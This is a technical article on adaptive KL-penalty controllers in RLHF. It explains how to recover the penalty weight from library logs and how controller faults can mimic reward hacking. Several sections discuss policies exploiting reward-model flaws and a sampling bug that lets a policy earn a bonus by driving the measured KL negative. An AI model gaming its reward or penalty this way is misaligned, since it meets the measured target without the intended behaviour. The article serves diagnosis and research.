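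| KL passed to the controller | Next β with K = 0.1 (code) | Next β with K = 0.2 (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0980 | 0.0960 |
| 0.3 | 0.1000 | 0.0998 |
| 0.4 | 0.1020 | 0.1038 |

Three updates make little difference, but 35 saturated updates in the same direction would double β with the code's value and nearly quadruple it with the paper's. Either version could change in a later release, or someone could edit the constant in their own copy. The log therefore needs to include the exact code version, such as a commit identifier, and any local changes.

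### From β to the effective rate

In the invented run, the penalty is included in the reward and the reward gain is 0.5, so the effective rate is β/0.5. It starts at 0.220 raw units per nat, falls to 0.201 by update 6, and returns to 0.220 after the restart. The rewards at update 6 give the same rate. The penalty there is 0.603 on the rescaled scale, or about 1.21 raw units, which over 6 nats is 0.201 per nat.

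If the code rescales rewards differently, the conversion uses the matching formula from the previous section and the standard deviation or length from the same update. Suppose the code divides scores by a running standard deviation, which falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while β rises from 0.100 to 0.110. The effective rate is β times the standard deviation, so it falls from 0.200 to 0.165, even though the penalty would appear to strengthen in a plot of β alone.

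Old TRL can rescale scores in this way. It doesn't log the running standard deviation, but you can usually recover it from two fields that it does log. `env/reward_std` is the standard deviation of the rewards that the user's script passes to the logging function, usually the raw ones, and `ppo/std_scores` is the standard deviation of the scores after rescaling and clipping. With clipping off and a single process, dividing the first by the second gives the running standard deviation. With several processes the result is approximate, because `ppo/std_scores` is then an average of each process's standard deviation.

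In GRPO, the log should include each group's standard deviation, because the exchange rate differs between groups. If two groups have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, using their average of 0.3 gives the wrong exchange rate for both.

### When the logged KL is not the controller's KL

Replay works only with the number that the controller received. Consider a batch with two responses, one of 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 5 nats and one of 900 tokens with a log-ratio of 9 nats. There are at least three reasonable averages:

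- 7 nats per response
- 0.014 nats per token, dividing the total of 14 nats by 1,000 tokens
- 0.03 nats per token, taking each response's average first (0.05 and 0.01) and then averaging those

With a target of 0.02 nats per token, the second figure is 30% below the target and the third is 50% above it. For the same batch, the controller would lower β in the first case and raise it in the other. If the controller used one average and the log records another, the replayed β can move in the wrong direction even though every logged number is correct.

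The KL target is ambiguous in the same way, because it could apply per token or per response. verl's sample settings list a target of 0.1 and a maximum response length of 512 tokens. A full-length response could diverge by about 51 nats in total if the target applied per token, but only 0.1 nats if it applied per response.

Smoothing is another problem because the controller clips each batch's error before updating β. Suppose the target is 6 nats, and one batch in ten has a KL of 12 while the other nine have 5.33, so the average is 6. A replay on the ten-batch average would leave β unchanged. The actual controller would clip the large error to 0.2, and the nine small negative errors would outweigh it. β would fall by about 8% every ten updates and by more than half over 100 updates. Many plotting tools smooth curves by default, so replay needs the underlying values rather than numbers from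 a chart.

Rounding causes much less error. With a target of 6 nats, a K of 0.1 and KL values rounded to one decimal place, the replayed β is typically off by about 1.5% after 1,000 unsaturated updates.

Old TRL logs several fields with KL in their names, but its controller uses only `objective/kl`, which compares the policy with the reference. `ppo/policy/approxkl` and `ppo/policy/policykl` compare the policy before and after an update. Hugging Face's *Logging* guide describes `objective/kl` as the divergence between the old and new policies, but the code computes it from the reference policy's log-probabilities. If a user chooses the squared or absolute log-ratio as the penalty estimator, `objective/kl` holds the average of that quantity, and the controller adjusts the penalty weight to move that average toward the target.

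### Restarts

A restart doesn't disrupt the replay if the code saves β and reloads it. RL4LMs has functions that save and restore the target and the current β. They don't save K or the clip, so β could adjust at a different rate if the run resumes under a different version of the code.

Old TRL creates its controller from the initial β whenever a script creates a trainer, so a resumed run goes back to that value unless the script restores the latest one itself. The same can happen in verl. By default, its checkpoints hold the model, the optimizer and extra state such as random-number generators and the learning-rate schedule. The documentation doesn't mention the KL controller among these contents, and verl creates the controller with the coefficient from the settings. verl also resumes from the latest checkpoint automatically, so a crashed job could restart with a different β without anyone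 choosing it.

Suppose β has risen from 0.15 to 0.60 when the job restarts, and the restart resets it to 0.15. Even at the maximum rate of 2% per update, β takes 70 updates to return to 0.60. After 35 updates, the penalty still has only half its previous weight, so the policy can move well past the KL target before β recovers.

A restart can also replace the reference policy. If a script doesn't give old TRL's trainer a reference model, the trainer copies the policy it has just loaded. This is correct at the start of a run, but a resumed run copies the partly trained policy. The measured KL then drops to zero, and the controller starts lowering β even though the policy may be many nats from the original model. Hugging Face's documentation describes the same default for the current trainer. In old TRL, runs that train a small adapter on top of frozen weights avoid the problem because the trainer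 gets the reference policy by switching the adapter off.

If the log records the reference checkpoint at each restart, a reader can detect this error. Otherwise, the reader could mistake the drop in KL for the policy returning to its starting point.

### What each library records

The libraries differ most in whether β appears in the log at all:

| Code | Where β appears | Other useful fields | Main risk of error |
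|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | in the log, as `kl_coef` | KL, score, total score | using the wrong K for the batch size |
| Old TRL | in the log, as `objective/kl_coef` | KL, raw and rescaled scores, penalty, response length | mixing token and response averages |
| Current TRL | in the settings, as `kl_coef` | KL, score, total reward, penalty | missing the estimator or whitening setting |
| open-instruct | in the settings | KL, score, total reward, penalty, response length | overlooking other rewards within the score |
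| verl | in the settings (starting value) | KL metrics from each update | reading a coefficient that is switched off |
| RL4LMs | in the controller's saved state | target KL | using the paper's K |

The current TRL trainer keeps β constant, so recording it once in the settings is enough. If the settings are lost, β can be recovered by applying the accounting identity to the documented fields `objective/scores`, `objective/rlhf_reward` and `objective/kl`. open-instruct uses the same names and defines its KL as a sum over each response's tokens.

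verl's settings need more care because they contain two coefficients. One belongs to the penalty in the loss, and its documented default is 0.001. The other belongs to the penalty in the reward, and only this one has an adaptive controller. Each penalty has its own switch, and the sample settings turn both off. That configuration lists two positive coefficients, a horizon and a target, but the run it describes has no KL penalty. The documentation is also inconsistent about the reward-side coefficient, which is 0.005 in the sample and 0.001 in the accompanying text. The record should therefore contain the settings that the run actually loaded.

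In verl's *PPO Ray Trainer*, the training code computes the scores and then calls a function that applies the KL penalty and returns KL metrics. This function also receives the controller, so a reader can check its code to see how the installed version averages the KL and whether it returns β.

Some projects add the missing fields. MaxEnt-GRPO's *Source code for maxent_grpo.training.telemetry.trl_logging* extends TRL's GRPO trainer to log β and controller diagnostics at each step. This takes little work, and the identity and replay are then needed only as checks.

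### Checking signs and averages in the code

Descriptions of these fields are less reliable than the code. Hugging Face's post on the 2019 implementation defines the non-score reward as β times the log-ratio and adds it to the score, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. The post's example has a score of 0.4 and three tokens with log-ratios of −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, which sum to 0.261. With a β of 0.15, the post's formula gives a total reward of 0.439. Ziegler and colleagues' published objective subtracts the penalty, which gives 0.361. Old TRL and verl also subtract it in their code.

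The penalty field has two sign conventions. Old TRL's code stores a negative number and adds it to the score. The documentation of current TRL and open-instruct describes a positive number that the code subtracts. Both conventions give the same total reward, so the safest way to find the penalty is to subtract the total reward from the score instead of reading the penalty field.

In old TRL, that field also has a different unit. `objective/kl` sums over each response's tokens before averaging, but `ppo/mean_non_score_reward` averages over tokens. If each response in the invented run had 24 tokens, the penalty field at update 6 would be −0.0251. Dividing by the KL of 6 nats gives −0.0042, which looks like a very weak penalty with the wrong sign. Multiplying that by −24 gives the correct β of 0.1004.

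The old logging guide says instead that the field equals `objective/kl` times `objective/kl_coef`, which would be +0.603. An earlier edition of the guide, for version 0.4.7, calls it the "mean negated KL penalty", which has the right sign but doesn't mention the averaging. The response length also needs a check in runs with several processes, because old TRL averages the KL over all processes but computes the mean response length from only one process's share of the batch.

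### Public logs that include β

The 2019 code has public logs on Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report* compares runs of OpenAI's original code, using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with Hugging Face's reproduction. The fields listed for both include the KL, β, the score and the total score. A reader can therefore check that the total score is the score minus the KL penalty, then recompute β and compare it with the logged values.

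Replay can use the starting β of 0.15, the target of 6 nats and the horizon of 10,000 that Hugging Face lists, but K also depends on the batch size. The batch size can be identified from the second value of β. With the KL near zero in the first batch, β falls from 0.15 to 0.1485 if the batch size is 512 and to 0.1469 if it is 1,024. The length of the run doesn't identify the batch size, because the released settings and the paper's both lead to about 1,953 updates.

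The GitHub repository *lm human preference details* contains a command that retrieves these fields for the sentiment, descriptiveness and Reddit summarization tasks. The command has an option to scan the full history, which matters for replay because Weights & Biases returns only a sample of the logged steps by default, and the replay would leave out the change in β at each missing step.

Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* is an older public example. It shows an early TRL run in which GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, in batches of 256, under an adaptive β. The run logged β, the penalty, and the prompts, responses and rewards at each step. Anyone with the same sentiment classifier can therefore recompute the raw scores from the text instead of relying on the logged ones.

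## How much can be recovered when the log is incomplete?

A single missing column usually matters little. If β is missing, we can recover it by replay if the log has the KL for every batch, or from the accounting identity if it has the scores and total rewards. With larger gaps, we can recover only a range for β or a single value for the whole run.

| What survives | What it gives | Main assumption |
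|---|---|---|
| The rule, the starting β and every KL | β at every update | K is right |
| The rule, with a gap in the KL | a range for β | no restart in the gap |
| Smoothed KL values | an estimate of β that can drift | noise is small compared with the clip |
| Final policy, reference policy and reward | one exchange rate | the policy reached its optimum |
| Success rates before and after training | one exchange rate | the same, with right-or-wrong rewards |
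| Final policy and reference policy only | the final KL, but no exchange rate | none |

### Bounds from the clip

Suppose a log has neither KL nor β for 50 updates, but the run used the 2019 rule with K = 0.1. The clip limits each change in β to 2%, so at the end of the gap β is between 0.36 and 2.7 times its last known value (0.98^50 to 1.02^50). For a gap of 10 updates the range is 0.82 to 1.22 times, but for 200 updates it is 0.018 to 52 times, which is too wide to be useful.

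β may have moved far from the middle of the range. In the simulated run described earlier, it fell at the maximum rate for about 69 updates, then climbed at that rate for even longer.

Knowing β after a gap in the log narrows the range of values it could have taken during the gap. If β is 0.10 both before and after a gap of 50 updates, then it was between 0.061 and 0.164 halfway through, because it had only 25 updates to move away from 0.10 and 25 to return.

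Rough knowledge of the KL helps even more. With a target of 6 nats, any KL above 7.2 raises β by exactly 2% at each update. If a blurry chart shows that the KL stayed above 7.2 throughout the gap, the final β can be calculated exactly, and it is 2.7 times the earlier value. If the chart shows only that the KL stayed above 6, the final β is between 1 and 2.7 times the earlier value.

These bounds depend on K and on the update rule. With K = 0.82, as in the earlier example with eight responses per prompt, β could grow almost 2,000-fold in 50 updates. The penalty weight used by Feng and colleagues always stays between 0.5 and 2.5, however long the gap, while the PID controller of Hollinsworth and colleagues has a minimum weight but no maximum.

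### Smoothed and thinned KL values

Replaying the controller from smoothed KL values can give the wrong β because the controller clips each batch's error separately, and the discrepancy can grow quickly. In the earlier example, one batch in ten has a KL of 12 nats and the actual β holds steady. The average KL is 8% above the 6-nat target, so a replay from that average would double β in 87 updates.

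Symmetric noise also biases a replay from smoothed values. Suppose the true KL is 10% above target and single-batch measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 25% of the target. The clip cuts off more of the high readings than the low ones, so the average clipped error is 0.056 instead of 0.10. Over 50 updates, the real β rises by about 32%, while the replay gives a rise of 64%.

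If a log has been thinned to, say, one batch in ten, repeating each surviving value ten times avoids the bias, because the replay clips real measurements just as the controller did. But it also counts each value's noise ten times. With the scatter above, the replayed β would typically be off by a factor of nearly two after 200 updates. Interpolating linearly between the surviving values brings the bias back, because the interpolated points are averages of two measurements.

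### Fitting KL against β

If the log contains β for only part of a run, fitting a curve of KL against β to that part and using it to fill in the rest is misleading, because the controller set β in response to the KL.

In the simulated run, KL was 6 nats at three points in the table, where β was 0.03, 0.62 and 0.29. Across all nine rows, the correlation between KL and β was 0.01, even though a higher β always pulls the policy towards the reference in the simulation.

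Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a system responds to an input while a controller sets that input from the system's output. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) explains that the feedback makes the input depend on the noise in the output. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the input from the noise. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives a simple loop in which the usual correlation methods return the inverse of the feedback, which describes the controller instead of the system.

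A simplified version for KL and β has two equations. Let y be the deviation of the KL from its usual level, and u the deviation of log β:

y = G·u + v

u = s − F·y

G is the effect we want to know, v is noise in the KL, F is the feedback, and s is any change to log β that has nothing to do with the KL. From the loop equations that Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture at Linköping University, sets out, a regression of y on u converges to

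(G·S − F·V) / (S + F²·V)

where S and V are the variances of s and v. Let G be −2, so that raising log β by 0.1 lowers the KL by 0.2 nats. Let the controller raise log β by 0.5 for each nat of excess, which makes F equal to −0.5, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 nat:

| Standard deviation of outside changes to log β | Estimated effect (true value −2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 |
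| 1 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −1.8 |

With no outside changes, a stronger penalty appears to increase the divergence in the regression. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the general result that the estimate approaches the negative inverse of the controller when noise is large compared with the outside signal. The 2019 rule accumulates errors instead of responding within the same batch, so the bias would differ in size but have the same cause.

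Better methods exist, and *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) puts the main ones in a single framework, showing that most differ only in how they model the system and its noise. The direct method predicts each output from earlier inputs and outputs. According to Enqvist's lecture, it gives correct estimates under feedback if the data vary enough and the model can describe both the system and the noise. The noise model matters because the bias comes from correlation between the input and the output noise, as Ljung and Forssell point out in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (1999). *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives the same warning for nonlinear systems. A training run is a hard case because the policy's response to β changes as the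 policy learns.

Sometimes no method can separate the controller's effect on KL from the change that would have happened anyway. Gustavsson and colleagues consider a controller that sets the input to a fixed multiple of the latest output, which correspond here to β and KL. Suppose 70% of any excess KL remains from one batch to the next. With β fixed, 90% might have remained, which would mean the controller removed 20 percentage points, or all of it might have remained, which would mean the controller removed 30. The log fits both explanations equally well, even if the controller's gain is known. Switching between two gains during the run would distinguish them.

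Abdalmoaty and Smith also find that estimates are least accurate where control is best, so a run that held its KL exactly on target gives poor evidence about the effect of β. Changes in β are most useful when they were made for reasons unrelated to the KL. A restart that accidentally resets β is one example, though it may reset other things too. Separate runs at several constant values of β provide better evidence.

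### The slope method

Suppose the log is gone but the final policy, the reference policy and the reward model survive. If training reached its optimum, taking the logarithm of the optimal-policy formula gives

log(π/ρ) = r/β − log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Within a prompt, a plot of log-ratio against reward is therefore a straight line with slope 1/β. To estimate the slope:

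1. Sample several responses to each prompt.
2. Score them, and compute their log-probabilities under both policies at the training temperature.
3. Subtract each prompt's average score and average log-ratio.
4. Fit one line to the differences from all prompts, and take the reciprocal of its slope.

In the three-token example with β = 0.5, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −2.61, −0.61 and 1.39, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Each extra unit of reward adds 2 to the log-ratio, so β is 1/2.

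Step 3 is essential, as an example with two prompts shows. Each prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The responses score 0 and 1 on the first prompt, and 10 and 11 on the second. With β = 0.5, both prompts give log-ratios of −1.43 and 0.57. The slope within each prompt is 2, which is the correct value of 1/β, but a single line fitted through all four points has a slope of 0.02, which implies a β of about 50.

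The estimate depends on the reward's scale. With raw scores, the reciprocal of the slope is the effective exchange rate, regardless of the gain the code applied to the reward. Recovering the nominal β requires knowing that gain, but the effective rate is usually more useful.

The straight line also assumes that the policy alone determines the outcome. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that when an agent's tools or surroundings respond unpredictably, the log-ratios of its actions no longer add up to the exact reward. This is because the terms for the expected value of each new situation cancel only in a predictable environment.

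### Policies that stopped short of the optimum

The slope method's main weakness is that real policies may be far from their optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found such a gap after two million responses. They measured it by reweighting samples from the reference policy, but they could not draw enough samples at larger divergences, so checking for a gap is practical only when the KL is small.

An idealized model shows what an unfinished run does to the slope. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) studies a related kind of preference training, in which the policy's distance from the optimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update until noise limits it. Here η is the step size. For a fixed reward, the corresponding update moves log π a fraction ηβ of the way to its optimal value each time. Starting from the reference policy, the slope after t updates is

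(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) / β

With η = 0.01, the slope method would report these values:

| Updates | Estimate if β is 0.10 | Estimate if β is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.127 |
| 5,000 | 0.101 | 0.054 |

After 100 updates, the estimate is at least ten times too high in both cases and nearly the same for each. The slope at that stage is close to ηt, so it reflects how fast and how long the policy trained. It reflects the true β only later, and a weaker penalty delays this further. If two late checkpoints give clearly different slopes, the run was probably still in this early stage, or β was still changing.

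When β changes during the run, the final slope depends on its earlier values as well as its last one. In the same model, 500 updates at 0.20 followed by 500 at 0.05 give an estimate of 0.145. Reversing the order gives 0.209, which is higher than either true value. Many other histories of β would give the same estimates. A final checkpoint therefore yields at best one figure for the whole run, and each intermediate checkpoint yields one figure that lags behind β.

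More training does not always help. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this optimization gap from a misspecification gap, where the model cannot represent the optimal policy at all. In Dymetman's example, a three-token sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. At β = 0.1, training puts 97% of the probability on one of the nine correct sequences. All nine have the same reward, so their log-ratios should be equal under the formula. In the trained policy they are very different, so a fitted slope would mean little.

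### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β can be estimated from success rates alone. Let p be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt and μ the trained policy's. The optimal-policy formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β) before rescaling, so the odds of success rise by that factor:

μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β)·p/(1 − p)

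Write logit μ for log(μ/(1 − μ)), the log-odds. Taking logarithms and solving for β gives

β = 1 / (logit μ − logit p)

Dymetman works out the β needed for a final success rate of 90%. The last column follows from Dymetman's formula for the KL divergence of the optimal policy, μ·log(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)):

| Reference success rate | 1/β | β | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1.76 |
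| 50% | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The same final success rate can therefore result from very different penalties, depending on the model's initial success rate. The KL column helps check the estimated β. Raising success from 10% to 90% requires a KL of at least 1.76 nats, and the optimal policy has exactly that KL. If the measured KL is 10 nats per response, the policy has changed in ways that were not needed to raise the reward, and the estimated β is unreliable.

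Averaging success rates over prompts also causes errors. Suppose half the prompts start at 10%, half start at 90%, and the true β is 0.5. The first half rises to 45% and the second to 98.5%, so the average goes from 50% to 72%. Putting those averages into the formula gives a β of 1.07, more than twice the true value. A better method is to apply a trial β to each prompt's starting rate, then adjust β until the predicted average matches the observed one.

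Prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail give no information about β. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) notes that reweighting by reward leaves the distribution unchanged in these cases. Success rates close to 100% are nearly as unhelpful. If the reference policy solves a problem in half of its attempts and the trained policy solves it in 198 out of 200, the estimated β is 0.22, but with 199 successes it would be 0.19.

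GRPO needs a further correction because its effective rate is β·σ, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also observes. Since σ depends on the success rate μ, the final success rate has to be consistent with the penalty it produces. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes that success rate as a fixed point set by β and the reference policy's success rate. In large groups σ is √(μ(1 − μ)), or 0.3 at 90% success. For a model that went from 50% to 90% success, the inversion gives an effective rate of 0.45, so the β in the code would be 0.45/0.3, or about 1.5.

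That still assumes that the code's penalty has the gradient of the true KL. With k3 as a loss, the policy settles somewhere else. Treating each response as a single action and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an effective weight of

μ(1 − μ) / (μ − p)

For a rise in success rate from 50% to 90%, this is 0.225, and the β in the code would be 0.75. The β implied by these two success rates differs by a factor of two depending on a line of code that the checkpoints do not record.

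### When the reward is missing too

The two checkpoints alone are not enough to recover the exchange rate, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also notes. This limit led Feng and colleagues to a controller that uses only the sign of the average reward.

Researchers can still measure the final model's divergence from its reference, but they can't infer the penalty weight from that measurement alone. A divergence of 12 nats could result from a strong penalty and a large reward, or from a weak penalty and a small reward.

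## How can a controller make a run look like reward hacking when it is not?

People usually diagnose reward hacking from three signs: the score rises, the KL divergence rises, and the samples get worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists this pattern as the signature of "repetition hacking" and adds that a separate judge's ratings fall, usually over steps 50 to 150. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) calls a similar failure "pattern collapse". In its experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising without a matching gain in human or GPT-4 evaluations, and the responses became longer and more predictable.

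The first two signs are weak evidence of reward hacking, because a policy normally has to move away from the reference to earn a higher score. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a 7-billion-parameter OLMo run with β at zero, in which the reward rises over about a million episodes while the KL rises and then fluctuates. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. Longer, more predictable responses are also weak evidence, since *Secrets of RLHF* found the same early shift in every variant it tried, including the stable ones. The diagnosis therefore depends mostly on the samples getting worse, which can happen for reasons unrelated to flaws in the reward model.

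Mistaking a controller fault for reward hacking can lead to the wrong remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends responding to a fast-growing KL by raising β, adding an entropy bonus, sampling at a higher temperature or returning to an earlier checkpoint. With one of the faults below, raising β makes the problem worse.

### The slack start

Because the KL starts at zero, the controller in the simulated run described earlier lowered β from 0.15 to 0.03 before the policy reached the 6-nat target, and the KL then peaked at 17 nats. The average score in that simulation is √(2·KL), so we can add the two reward curves that an observer would see:

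| Update | KL (nats) | β | Score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 6 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 120 | 13 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 162 | 17 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 13 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 230 | 6 | 0.62 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| At rest | 6 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Score and KL rise sharply together until update 162, and then the total reward collapses. This is not reward hacking, because in the simulation the score measures exactly what we want. The policy is the same at updates 120 and 200, and the total reward is ten times lower at update 200 only because β changed.

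In a real run, the samples would probably get worse as well, since text tends to become less natural further from the reference policy. Some of this decline may be true reward hacking, since 17 nats may lie beyond the peak in gold score that Gao and colleagues found. The controller explains how the policy reached that KL, but not whether the policy is exploiting the reward model. An independent evaluator can test this by comparing the policy's samples with those of a constant-β run at the same KL. If they are equally good, the weak penalty explains the decline.

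β itself can also mislead. Hugging Face's logging guide warns that the coefficient "often increases before numerical instabilities". With a target-KL controller, that increase is usually a response to a high KL rather than the cause of the trouble.

### A retrained reward model

Suppose the same simulated run has settled at 6 nats with β at 0.29, and a retrained reward model then doubles every score. The logged score jumps from 3.5 to 6.9 before the policy has changed at all. The policy then starts to move, because the penalty is now only half as strong relative to the reward:

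| Updates since retraining | KL (nats) | β | Logged score | Score on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.33 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 29 | 9.1 | 0.47 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 59 | 6.0 | 0.81 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The logged score rises by 5.0 at its peak, but only 0.8 of that is improvement on the old scale. The controller limits the rise in KL, which would have climbed towards 24 nats with a constant β. But β passes its new resting value of 0.58 after about 39 updates and keeps rising, so the KL then dips below the target.

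Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this by normalizing each new reward model on the reference policy's responses. That removes most changes of scale, though two reward models with the same spread on those responses can still differ on the trained policy's responses. In some of their style runs, they used the controller and retrained the reward model 19 times. They collected labels faster early in the run and retrained each time the label count grew by a fixed amount, so the first retraining would have come after about 50 updates and about half of the retrainings in the first 30% of the run. A surge like the one above lasts longer than 50 updates, so β could still have been adjusting to one reward model when the next replaced it.

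Scoring one saved batch of responses with both reward models takes little compute and can check for this. If the new model gives the same text higher scores, that part of the jump in reward didn't come from the policy.

### Optimizer and advantage settings

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, plus a small constant that keeps the division stable. PyTorch's version in effect shrinks that constant early in training, starting at about 3% of its nominal value with Adam's usual settings. Parameters with very small gradients therefore take larger first steps than they would in TensorFlow, which the original 2019 code used.

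Hugging Face measured the difference while reproducing that code. They recorded the original run's prompts, responses and rewards, then trained on the same data with each optimizer. After two passes:

| Measure | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL per token | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
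| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

On the first batch, the approximate KL over a 24-token response is 0.057 nats with PyTorch's Adam and 0.009 with TensorFlow's, about a sixfold difference. This KL compares the policy before and after an update, and the policy before the first update is also the reference, so it approximates the KL the controller would receive next. Both values are far below a 6-nat target, so the controller would cut β by the same 1 or 2% in either case. The penalty is therefore already weak by the time the KL is high enough to indicate a problem.

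With the smallest GPT-2 model, the two optimizers performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam produced much larger spikes in both KL and score, especially on the sentiment task, where one seed reached the KL of 17.5 nats mentioned earlier. Hugging Face describes this as "undesirable over-optimization". Since changing the optimizer changed the size of the spikes, flaws in the reward model can't fully explain them. The policy may still have exploited those flaws once its KL reached 17 nats, but only an independent rating of that seed's samples could show whether it did.

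Advantage estimates can cause a similar breakdown. In *rlhf gpt2*, djdumpling (2025) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier's probability as the reward. The code copied each response's final reward onto every token, then used an advantage estimator that accumulates rewards over later tokens. The value model, which predicts future reward, could not track the growing totals, and two runs began producing gibberish. djdumpling interpreted their loss of variety as a sign of reward hacking.

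Reward hacking fits one of the runs, where loops of "good" and "one" scored 0.95 and 0.92. It fits the other run badly, because a policy that exploits its reward should score well. One gibberish sample in that run scored 0.89, but another scored only 0.014, and the model drifted towards negative text although the reward favoured positive text.

### Negative measured KL

Sampling noise can push the measured KL of a single batch below zero when the policy is close to the reference. If the average stays negative over many batches, the text probably doesn't come from the distribution that the code uses to compute the log-ratios.

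Write s for the distribution that the text actually comes from. The average log-ratio is then

measured KL = KL(s, ρ) − KL(s, π)

If s is the policy π, the second term is zero and the measurement is correct on average. Otherwise the measurement is too low or too high, and it is negative whenever s is closer to the reference than to the policy.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists two common causes of negative measured KL. One is top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. In the earlier three-token example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the policy's probabilities are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, the true KL is +0.03 nats. With k = 2, the sampler never picks the third token, which the policy has made much more likely, so the measured KL is −0.11 nats.

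The other cause is a minimum length, which forbids the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the reference gives that token a probability of 10% at each early position and the policy learns to give it 90%, leaving the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged. The sampler can't pick the end token there, so the text over those positions is exactly what the reference would have written. But every token that does appear has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. Ten such positions add up to −22 nats. (The FAQ describes the policy as lowering the end token's probability, but that would make the measured KL positive.)

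The code subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward, so a log-ratio of −22 nats at a β of 0.15 adds a bonus of 3.3. That is almost as much as the policy in the Gaussian example gained from all its training at a 6-nat target. Doubling β would double the bonus, so the usual remedy of raising β makes the problem worse here.

A target-KL controller adds a second problem. Because −22 nats is far below target, the controller lowers β at the maximum rate. This shrinks the bonus, but it also weakens the penalty on everything else the policy does. With an offset of −22, the rest of the response could diverge by about 28 nats before the measured KL reached a target of 6. A run that began with a sampling fault could therefore end in ordinary exploitation of the reward model.

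Padding can also make the controller adjust β in the wrong direction. Verma describes a bug in verl that counted padding as part of the response when the model never produced an end token, which distorted the KL and other statistics. Suppose a 200-token response diverges by 0.03 nats per token, but the code averages over 1,000 positions, 800 of them padding with a log-ratio of zero. The measured KL is then 0.006, so with a target of 0.02 the controller lowers β even though the policy is 50% over target. If the padding has negative log-ratios, the average can fall below zero.

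To save memory, some systems generate responses from a copy of the policy with less precise weights, which is a newer source of mismatch. Verma measured a KL of 6.86 per rollout between one such 4-bit copy and the full-precision policy, more than the 6-nat target of the 2019 descriptiveness runs.

### A measurement fault or an exploit?

A negative KL can be a plain measurement error, or the policy may be driving it down to collect the bonus. Three checks help to tell them apart:

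1. Look at the KL before the first update. The policy and the reference are identical at that point, so every log-ratio should be zero however the text was sampled. If it isn't, the code is treating the two models differently, for example by using different temperatures or numerical precision.
2. Take a later checkpoint, draw fresh responses by plain sampling and compute the KL again. If it is now positive, the sampling settings caused the negative values.
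3. Continue from that checkpoint with β at zero. The bonus is then gone, so a policy that was pursuing it has no further reason to push the measured KL down. If the KL keeps falling at the same rate, something else is responsible.

This kind of exploit does count as reward hacking, but the flaw is in the penalty, so a better reward model would not fix it. The FAQ recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length, and notes that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the reward function.

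Hugging Face's old PPO trainer printed warnings that help with this diagnosis. In *Unstable PPO training*, a thread on the company's forum, a user training a small Gemma model quotes two of them. The first was for a KL of −5,529.82, flagged as a possible precursor of failed training that is sometimes caused by wrong generation settings. The second appeared when the average ratio between the new and old policies' token probabilities reached about 2 × 10^15, against a limit of 10, and the trainer skipped the batch. A ratio that large suggests a numerical breakdown more than a policy gradually learning to exploit the reward. Among other fixes, the user tried setting a minimum length, which the FAQ advises against, and lowering the learning rate, which only delayed the failure.

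### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug, introduced during a code change, that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore optimized the model for negative sentiment while keeping its output close to natural language.

Their account makes sense if the code negated the whole total reward and, separately, the penalty inside it. Negating the total alone gives −r + β·log(π/ρ), which pays the policy for leaving the reference. The second reversal restores the penalty and leaves

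R = −r − β·log(π/ρ)

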